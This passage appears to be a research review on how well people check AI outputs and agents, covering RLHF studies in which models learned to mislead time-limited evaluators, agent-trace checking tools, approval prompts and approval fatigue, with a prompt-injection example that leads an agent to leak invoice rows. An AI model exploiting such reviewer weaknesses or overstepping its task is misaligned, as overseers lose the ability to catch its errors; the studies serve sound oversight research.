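How long it takes to check a model's answer also depends on how developers trained the model. Many models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually train a second model to imitate people's ratings, then train the first to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If raters are short of time, this training can reward the first model for making its errors harder to notice.

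*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The researchers tried two rewards for this model, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The second model wrote short programs, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests. The researchers rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

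| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness. The evaluators didn't try less hard after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and their average time on a program rose from 540 to 558 seconds, but their detection rate for programs fell from about 70 to 52 percent.

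After RLHF, the wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test before RLHF, but afterward some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. On the reading questions, the model became better at inventing evidence and at sticking to one line of argument.

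The three-minute limit matters a great deal because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too much to read in that time. More time might have restored much of the lost accuracy, but Wen and colleagues did not test that. Both models had 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the percentages can't be applied to current systems. The incentive does not depend on a model's size, though, and when the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

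Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers to school maths problems. It got better at them, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution, and no calculator or paper, became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were right.

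The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. In each round, they trained the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained the large model in two roles: a "helpful" role, writing correct solutions that the checker would accept, and a "sneaky" role, writing wrong ones that it would accept. They trained the next checker on these solutions, which contained increasingly subtle errors.

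In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and needed less time to reach a correct judgement. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model produced before this training, although the model now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

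A short check may miss a mistake like the one in this sneaky solution. Tom and Jerry want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each pays $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. Every step looks sensible, and a reader without a calculator has to redo the division to find the mistake.

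People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds in a pilot with 10 participants. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the result. There is much stronger evidence that training can make correct solutions quicker to check.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before their final answer. People can check the answer by looking for mistakes in these steps, even though the steps may not reflect how the model arrived at it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people had to decide whether solutions to school maths problems were correct and, if a solution was wrong, find the wrong step.

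| Format | Errors detected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown step by step, with colour coding | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The diagram made people both faster and more accurate, which is rare in these experiments, though it saved only about seven seconds. The solutions came from a pool of 450 wrong ones and 50 right ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often people reject right answers. In ordinary use most answers are right, so a format that made people more suspicious could waste more time than it saved.

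*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) measured false alarms separately from how often people found real errors. Its 50 participants read reasoning by GPT-5, a model from 2025, in six formats. The researchers had inserted one error into some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants saw errors in 7.7 percent of the correct solutions and found the faulty step in 95.5 percent of the wrong ones. When GPT-5 first wrote a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 19.2 and 57.1 percent. When it divided the problem into smaller problems, they were 20.8 and 90.5 percent.

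Participants' preferences were a poor guide to these results. The plan was the most popular format overall, and participants most often picked the smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, although that format produced the most false alarms. Each participant judged one problem in each of the six formats, so each format had only about 25 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. The gap in false alarms between the best and worst formats comes to about three people. The gap in finding errors between plain steps and the plan is more convincing. Lim and colleagues logged the time for each item, but their main results concern accuracy and ratings, so it isn't clear whether the plain steps were also faster to check.

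*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divided solutions into self-contained steps and let users click a step to see which earlier steps it relied on. Users rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. It could well speed up checking, since readers would not have to search for where a number came from, but the ratings alone don't prove that.

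The solutions in these experiments were also short, with four to seven steps in the study by Zhou and colleagues and an average of fewer than four in the study by Lim and colleagues. In both studies, researchers planted the errors. A model trained to win approval may make errors that are harder to spot, as in the RLHF experiment, and a reader may have to find them in many pages of reasoning.

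## Experiments on checking what an agent has done

To find an agent's mistake, such as a wrong filter, a page it never opened or a price it guessed, a person has to reconstruct enough of the run to see where it happened. In 2026, two groups of researchers built tools to make this easier, timed people checking web agents' work and counted the errors they caught. With the tools, people checked somewhat faster and felt more confident, but did not clearly catch more errors.

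### What people miss in an ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research tool for watching and steering a web agent. Its trace links each action to a screenshot.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart and in 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. They failed in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

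In the aquarium task, the most common problem was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

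Some tasks had no single right answer. Aquarium tickets, for example, cost different amounts on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so they were lenient in counting ten failures out of twelve.

The trace was sometimes wrong. In the failed pizza order, it showed three items being added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In other cases, the trace contained a clear warning that people chose to ignore. One participant saw that the agent had taken its aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

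These failure rates combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to catch or repair them. To measure detection alone, the researchers had to give everyone the same finished runs.

### How a reasonable process persuades people

They did this in the second study, where participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of three summaries of the run. They then had to say whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge from the information given. The researchers made the summaries by hand:

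- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text justified the answer and linked its claims to screenshots.
- A requirements list showed which of the question's conditions the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

The full trace was always available too.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time |
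|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements list | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The requirements list led to the best judgements and took the longest. However, each summary came with its own three questions, so the questions may explain some of the difference. "Insufficient information" was also scored as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries.

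People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". Checking the plan makes sense, since an agent that starts on an irrelevant website probably won't find the right answer, but an agent can follow a good plan badly. If the agent misreads a page, the flowchart box for that step looks the same as if it had read the page correctly.

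A flowchart can still reveal a missing step. For one question, the agent had to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. Another participant thought the flowchart helped find errors only when an overall assumption was wrong.

The mere presence of evidence also persuaded people. One person accepted a wrong answer because every criterion they could think of had supporting evidence. When several screenshots supported the same claim, people did not always look at all of them.

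With the requirements list, a reader starts from the question and checks whether the agent met each of its conditions. The list also showed what the agent had failed to find, which one participant said the other two summaries left out entirely. But several people found the list hard to follow without the order of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, which probably explains some of the extra time the list took.

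Before checking each answer, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand. For each of the three sets of questions, their estimates averaged between 7.1 and 7.7 minutes, about as long as the checking took. Thinking aloud and writing down their reasons made the checking take longer. The tasks may also have taken longer by hand than the averages suggest, because the highest estimate participants could choose was "10+" minutes. Even so, it is far from clear that participants saved much time by delegating.

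### Faster checks without more caught errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most useful parts of the three summaries in a new interface. It showed the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was uncertain, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

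Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and all came from real runs with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Participants could use a web browser freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
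| Mean time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The data are too weak to support the abstract's claim that the new design reduced the time people spent finding errors. For all answers together, the saving was 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a saving of 1.95 to a loss of 1.26. For caught errors, it was 0.65, with an interval from a saving of 1.54 to a loss of 0.12. Both intervals include zero, so the design may have saved no time.

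It follows from the averages in the paper that participants caught 54 percent of the wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the ordinary trace.

The confidence ratings are more worrying, because people using the new interface were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which might have prompted them to look again if the stakes had been higher. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface, but the confidence interval for the rise in confidence in those answers just excludes zero.

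The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the requirements from the agent's account of its work, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. One participant said the tick made the system look "100% confident". Someone who mistakes the ticks for an independent check will feel reassured by them.

People also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Omissions are especially hard to find this way. One participant said of checking whether a search was complete, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." In one task, the agent had to identify which of Apple's directors had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined the board. It named one director, but there were three. A reader could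 confirm everything about that director and still accept an incomplete answer.

### Rebuilding the pages an agent relied on

Zhang and colleagues tried to shorten the search for relevant material. In the 96 web-agent runs they labelled by hand, only about a quarter of the steps were needed to trace or verify the answer. Agents visited an average of 5.2 pages per run, of which 2.2 were relevant. The relevant steps included searches, filters and sort orders as well as pages with facts on them, because an agent that filters a list wrongly can copy a price from it correctly and still give the wrong answer.

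Labelling the runs took about 20 hours, or 12 minutes per run. The agents used o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 models that got only about 40 percent of these benchmarks' tasks right. A better agent would probably take fewer wrong turns, so a larger share of its steps might be worth reading.

HANSEL, the tool the researchers built, finds the relevant pages automatically. It first converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps, each with the agent's observation, reasoning and action, and the web address. It then groups consecutive steps at the same address into a page. Next, it gives the question, the agent's answer and the list of pages to a language model, GPT-5.4, which picks out the pages the answer is based on and the relevant text or settings on each. The model leaves out abandoned plans, blocked pages and repeated information.

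HANSEL then opens the selected pages in a live browser and repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters, so each page returns to the state it was in when the agent used it. The apartment hunter in the Detroit example can therefore correct the location without setting up the rest of the search again. HANSEL also highlights the relevant parts of each page in red.

The selection is fairly accurate. HANSEL found 86 percent of the pages that the human labellers had marked, and 80 percent of its selections were pages they had marked. It cut the number of pages from 497 to 227. Its mistakes included highlighting text that came from the agent's reasoning and did not appear on the page. HANSEL is instructed to select evidence of how the agent reached its answer, even if that evidence doesn't establish that the answer is correct. A page the agent should have visited but didn't will therefore not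 appear.

Fourteen people each did eight tasks, for 112 trials in all, alternating between HANSEL and a plainer interface that showed the agent's answer, source links and a step-by-step trace. The agent's answer was right on four tasks and wrong on the other four. Participants had five minutes per task to submit what they thought was the correct answer.

| Measure | Plainer interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
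| Mean time when the submitted answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct answer submitted when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Mean confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving was statistically significant, and it was about as large when the researchers included trials with wrong submissions. Participants also reported less effort. Overall accuracy rose from 75.0 to 82.1 percent, but this difference was not significant. When the agent was wrong, participants made two more correct submissions out of 28. Their confidence rose significantly.

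### Why people run the task again

A source link usually opens a page in its default state. If the agent filtered and sorted a list before choosing an item, someone who follows the link sees the list unfiltered and in its default order. The trace records the agent's clicks on the filters, but those don't show what was on the page afterwards. The person can find out by setting the same filters again, but that means repeating much of the task.

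Participants using the plainer interface did this. One task was to find a popular game on the online store Steam and count the reviews from players who had spent over 100 hours on it and mainly used a particular handheld console. One participant kept returning to the trace and repeated the agent's sorting and filtering one step at a time. People finished without using a separate browser in only 2 of the 42 successful trials, and in some of the others they skipped the agent's work and started the task in that browser.

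Nobody who succeeded with HANSEL started that way, and in 23 of the 46 successful trials people never left the tool. That number might have been higher under better conditions. Participants used the tool remotely through a video call, and six said they opened pages in a separate browser because the built-in view was too small.

Redoing the task from scratch can turn up a source the agent overlooked, whereas someone who sees only the agent's pages depends on the agent having looked in the right places. As a participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said, "We can only validate by the path they go through." Many participants in their third study also did the tasks themselves, which the researchers think may have evened out accuracy between the two interfaces. Tools that make people less inclined to start from scratch save time, but they may also remove one of the few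 checks unaffected by the agent's mistakes.

### Comparing the two experiments

HANSEL saved about 37 seconds per correct trial, roughly three times the average saving from the requirements interface. HANSEL isn't necessarily the better tool, though, because Zhang and colleagues compared it with a weaker alternative. Their comparison interface had links and text, while the ordinary trace in the other experiment already had screenshots that showed which filters the agent had applied. Part of HANSEL's advantage may come from showing users the page as the agent saw it. The requirements interface also had more parts to learn, which half of its users mentioned as a difficulty.

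The requirements and highlights in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were made by hand. An automatic version would make mistakes, so people might do worse with it. HANSEL selected its pages automatically, so its results already include the effect of its mistakes.

In both experiments, people were more confident with the new tool, most likely because it made the agent's process easier to follow, but there was only weak evidence that they were more accurate. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants used HANSEL's pages to start their own investigation. Others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted the answer, which was the same mistake made by the people who trusted the flowchart.

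The samples were too small for either experiment to rule out a useful improvement in error detection. The experiments are also not fully independent, because both took questions from AssistantBench, a collection of realistic web tasks, and both used the same two questions about museum passes.

The experiments also had unusual conditions. Half of the agents' answers were wrong, everyone knew their job was to check, and each task had a known answer that a person could often verify within five minutes. The agents in the timed experiments only looked up information, so nobody had to discover an unwanted purchase or a deleted file. All the runs had finished before checking began. A person who approves actions during a run has less information, because the consequences are not yet visible.

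### Coding agents

Two experiments with longer and more technical traces found gains in both speed and accuracy. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's log into a diagram of its steps and how they depend on one another. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard that separates an agent's reasoning, commands, files and use of time. The traces in the *AgentGUI* experiment came from agents that trained an image classifier or improved the instructions for a model answering medical questions.

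| Experiment | People | Time per question, older display → new | Correct answers, older display → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 99.7 → 44.0 seconds | 76% → 95% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 145 → 90 seconds | 80% → 93% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. But participants were answering specific questions about the trace, such as what the agent had done, where an error was or how long a stage had taken. Zhao and colleagues also told people where in the interface to look. Yan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and asking where an error is reveals that there is one.

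An overseer usually starts without such a question, and has to decide that the file list is worth looking at before a better one can save any time. These experiments therefore show that a good display helps people find and understand information in a trace faster, but not that it helps them decide whether the work is correct. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its five participants looked for patterns the researchers had specified, such as a command repeated at least 20 times.

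The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people checked a coding agent's short Python programs, shows that finding defects depends heavily on what people check for. Participants completed a round of three tasks, saw how well they had done, and then completed a second round. They did more than the compulsory check in about 92 percent of cases with a hidden defect in the first round and 91 percent in the second, but they fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In the second round, more of their checks were aimed at what the task required, and they were better at recognising a defect when a check exposed it.

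One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capitalization, so they tested this themselves and found that it didn't. Others asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. That can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but otherwise a passing test may make them more confident without showing that the program works.

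People who rated themselves as more skilled in Python fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. A better display may therefore do little to help someone who can't work out what a correct program should do.

Visible failures also made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Only six people were in the latter group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, reliable agents will be harder to oversee in one respect, because their rare errors will usually follow a long run of successes.

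More information alone does not solve this problem, even for AI reviewers. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Fan (2026) found that giving AI reviewers a coding agent's full trace as well as its code only raised the share of known problems they found from 23.0 to 25.9 percent. Other ways of presenting the trace worked better. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a comparable experiment planned with people, in which developers will review an agent's code either by itself or with the original prompt, a short summary or the full record of the session. The researchers will measure defects found, false alarms and review time together.

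### Research agents and long runs

A research agent may work for hours and produce far more material than anyone can check in five minutes. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers to review agent runs on questions they had chosen. The runs averaged 84 minutes and produced about 170 items each, including papers the agents had found, hypotheses, experiments and reports. Participants had 20 minutes for each review, or about seven seconds per item.

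Participants reviewed one run with a standard chat window and document viewer and another with Atlas, which added a tree of the agent's decisions and several ways to arrange its output. Both interfaces recorded the directions the agent had rejected or postponed, but people often failed to find them in the chat transcript. With Atlas, their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0 out of 7, and their median workload rating fell from 12.0 to 8.8 out of 20.

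Review time was fixed, so these results can't show whether Atlas saved time. They also can't show whether people understood the runs correctly, because the researchers asked people to rate their own understanding but didn't test them on errors in the runs. In the web experiments, confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy, so better ratings are weak evidence of better oversight. Some participants said both interfaces were equally useful for the harder judgements, such as whether the findings answered the research question.

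Six of the participants went on to use Atlas in their own work for about a week, and the tree helped at least one of them correct a mistake. That participant had concluded from the agent's summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset.

Twenty minutes may also be much less than such reviews normally take. Before building Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who regularly used agents. The interviewees' estimates of how long it took to make sense of a run ranged from half an hour to more than two hours. One typically ran agents for 5 to 30 minutes and then spent 30 minutes to an hour working out what the agents had done.

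## Approving an agent's actions one by one

Checking an agent's work after it finishes can't prevent a mistake such as deleting the wrong folder, so many coding agents stop and ask for approval before a risky action. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It reads and searches files without asking, because neither changes anything. When it asks, the person can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind. Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with an automated check for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

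### Reading a command and imagining its effect

To answer an approval prompt well, a person has to read the command, work out what it would do on this computer, and decide whether that falls within what they asked for. Working out the effect is usually the hard part, because a short command can set off a long script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a routine command for this job, but what it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. The prompt looks the same whether the command will remove only the build folder or the source code and its whole history. Most products show just the raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks among the least informative designs.

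Sometimes the problem with an action comes from a step the agent took much earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so the person can refuse for the right reason only if they know how the agent made the file.

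Few people do this work for every prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes one developer's complaint that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 software practitioners who answered its survey questions about permission requests, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Of the 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to make prompts go away. Anthropic and many researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue.

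### A test with planted commands

To measure how many dangerous commands people let through, researchers have to plant some, because people's accounts of their own habits can't provide that number. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest such test so far.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, each tester saw one approval prompt that showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved.

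Only 143 testers refused the planted commands, a detection rate of 13.6 percent, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The announcement calls the participants "professional testers", and a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls them "paid developers". They could presumably understand a command, but Anthropic published nothing about their experience. It also gave no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

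Anthropic published no decision times either. The test therefore shows how often people missed a dangerous command, but not how long they took to approve it or whether more time would have helped.

The decline during a session is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything unread get through prompts faster and may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Some of the decline could therefore come from a different mix of testers late in the session, rather than from individual testers paying less attention.

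The testers also had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the test to justify replacing approval prompts with its own automated check as the default. Willison accepted that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but asked for independent confirmation of the announcement's claims about attacks through hidden instructions. Anthropic conceded in its earlier article that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

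These weaknesses make 13.6 percent a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. But the main finding probably holds, because even if the true detection rate were three times as high, people would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

### Approval rates and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts in ordinary use. In August the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

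The approval rate alone can't show whether users catch dangerous commands. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9 percent, while someone who never reads the prompts would approve 100 percent. Actual users refuse about 30 in a thousand, presumably most of them for reasons other than danger, such as an agent heading in the wrong direction. Whether those 30 include the dangerous command changes the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

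The rise from 93 to 97 percent is equally ambiguous. Users may have grown more tired of prompts, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. People can also switch prompts off, so the figures cover only the prompts that remain.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The planted commands are evidence that people click through prompts, but they plausibly do read plans, since a plan comes in ordinary language at a natural stopping point and a person can hardly ask for changes without reading some of it. The rejection rate doesn't show whether they catch dangerous steps, because people also reject plans to revise them or for other reasons unrelated to safety, such as a missing feature or a different taste in design. A user who sends back four plans in ten could still overlook a step that deletes a database. To find out how often users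 miss such steps, someone would have to plant them in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts.

There is some evidence that developers who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the others it was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. They may be more careful in general, or the diff may give them something concrete to check that a command alone doesn't.

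Harmful actions get past manual approval in real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The rate in ordinary sessions must be much lower, since all of the graded sessions had been flagged.

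### Timed experiments on approval

Two experiments from outside the company recorded how long people took. In the first, Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 decisions each. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Median time per decision | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
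| Short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People who saw more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe actions. One display contained the same facts as the full log but joined the relevant steps into one statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the full log. It may also have reduced unsafe approvals, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each display.

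In two thirds of the unsafe cases, the violation was visible only in earlier steps, so people could have studied the short description for a minute without finding the problem. The consequence display, which provided the missing evidence, roughly doubled the time per decision. At the median times, a hundred prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence display.

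People decided faster in the second experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Plain-language prompts described what each action would do.

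People who reviewed each action before it ran spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per prompt. They blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1 percent of those the task required. Some of the actions that went too far may have been reasonable to allow. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

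Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions, as they should have if fatigue were the whole problem. In a second group, a model screened the actions first and left 10 prompts. These people took 12 seconds per prompt but blocked only 53.9 percent of the excessive actions. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40 percent of the excessive actions, mainly because they approved two thirds of those they were asked about. Including the time to set the rules, they spent 129 seconds, which was not reliably less than the first group's 142 seconds. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random. Eighteen prompts are also too few to test what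 happens after fifty.

In the first experiment, people caught 45 percent of unsafe actions even with the shortest display. In the second, they caught 60 percent when they had to approve every action. The catch rate in Anthropic's test was 13.6 percent. The tasks differ in many ways, but notably, between two fifths and half of the actions in the independent experiments were bad, and reviewing them was the participants' only job. Anthropic's testers were coding at the same time and saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

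### Rare signals and long watches

Psychologists have studied how people watch for rare signals since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth began investigating in 1943 why British airmen watching radar screens missed German submarines. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on, and this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, was already clear after the first half hour.

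*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline in vigilance with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Warnings to read every prompt carefully may therefore achieve little. Approval prompts also provide almost no feedback, because a person who approves a bad command often sees nothing go wrong. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people found more hidden defects after seeing the results of their first round, though practice may have contributed.

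The share of unsafe actions that people catch depends on how rare those actions are, as well as on how much time people spend reviewing. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one disk was slightly larger. A larger disk appeared in between 2 and 36 percent of the rows. When larger disks were rarer, people became less willing to report one, so they caught a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. Experiments in which half of an agent's actions are unsafe therefore probably overestimate the share people would catch in ordinary use, where unsafe actions are rarer.

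Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. Signal detection theory separates two possible causes, a change in sensitivity and a change in the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, measured as the number of standard deviations between the average evidence for each. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. In 1963, one team attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and another to lower sensitivity, and later studies have supported both explanations. A third possibility is that people's attention lapses for part of the time. In some theories, long watches are also demanding and use up mental resources, which *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls resource depletion.

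A detection rate alone can't settle the matter, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out, because false alarms are needed too. The same limit applies to Anthropic's test. Suppose its testers refused 3 percent of safe commands early in a session, when they caught 17 percent of dangerous ones. Their detection rate could then fall to 5 percent in at least three ways:

- They become worse at recognising danger but need as much suspicion as before to refuse. They still refuse 3 percent of safe commands.
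- They recognise danger as well as before but need more suspicion to refuse. In the standard model, with two normal distributions of equal width, they now refuse about 0.5 percent of safe commands.
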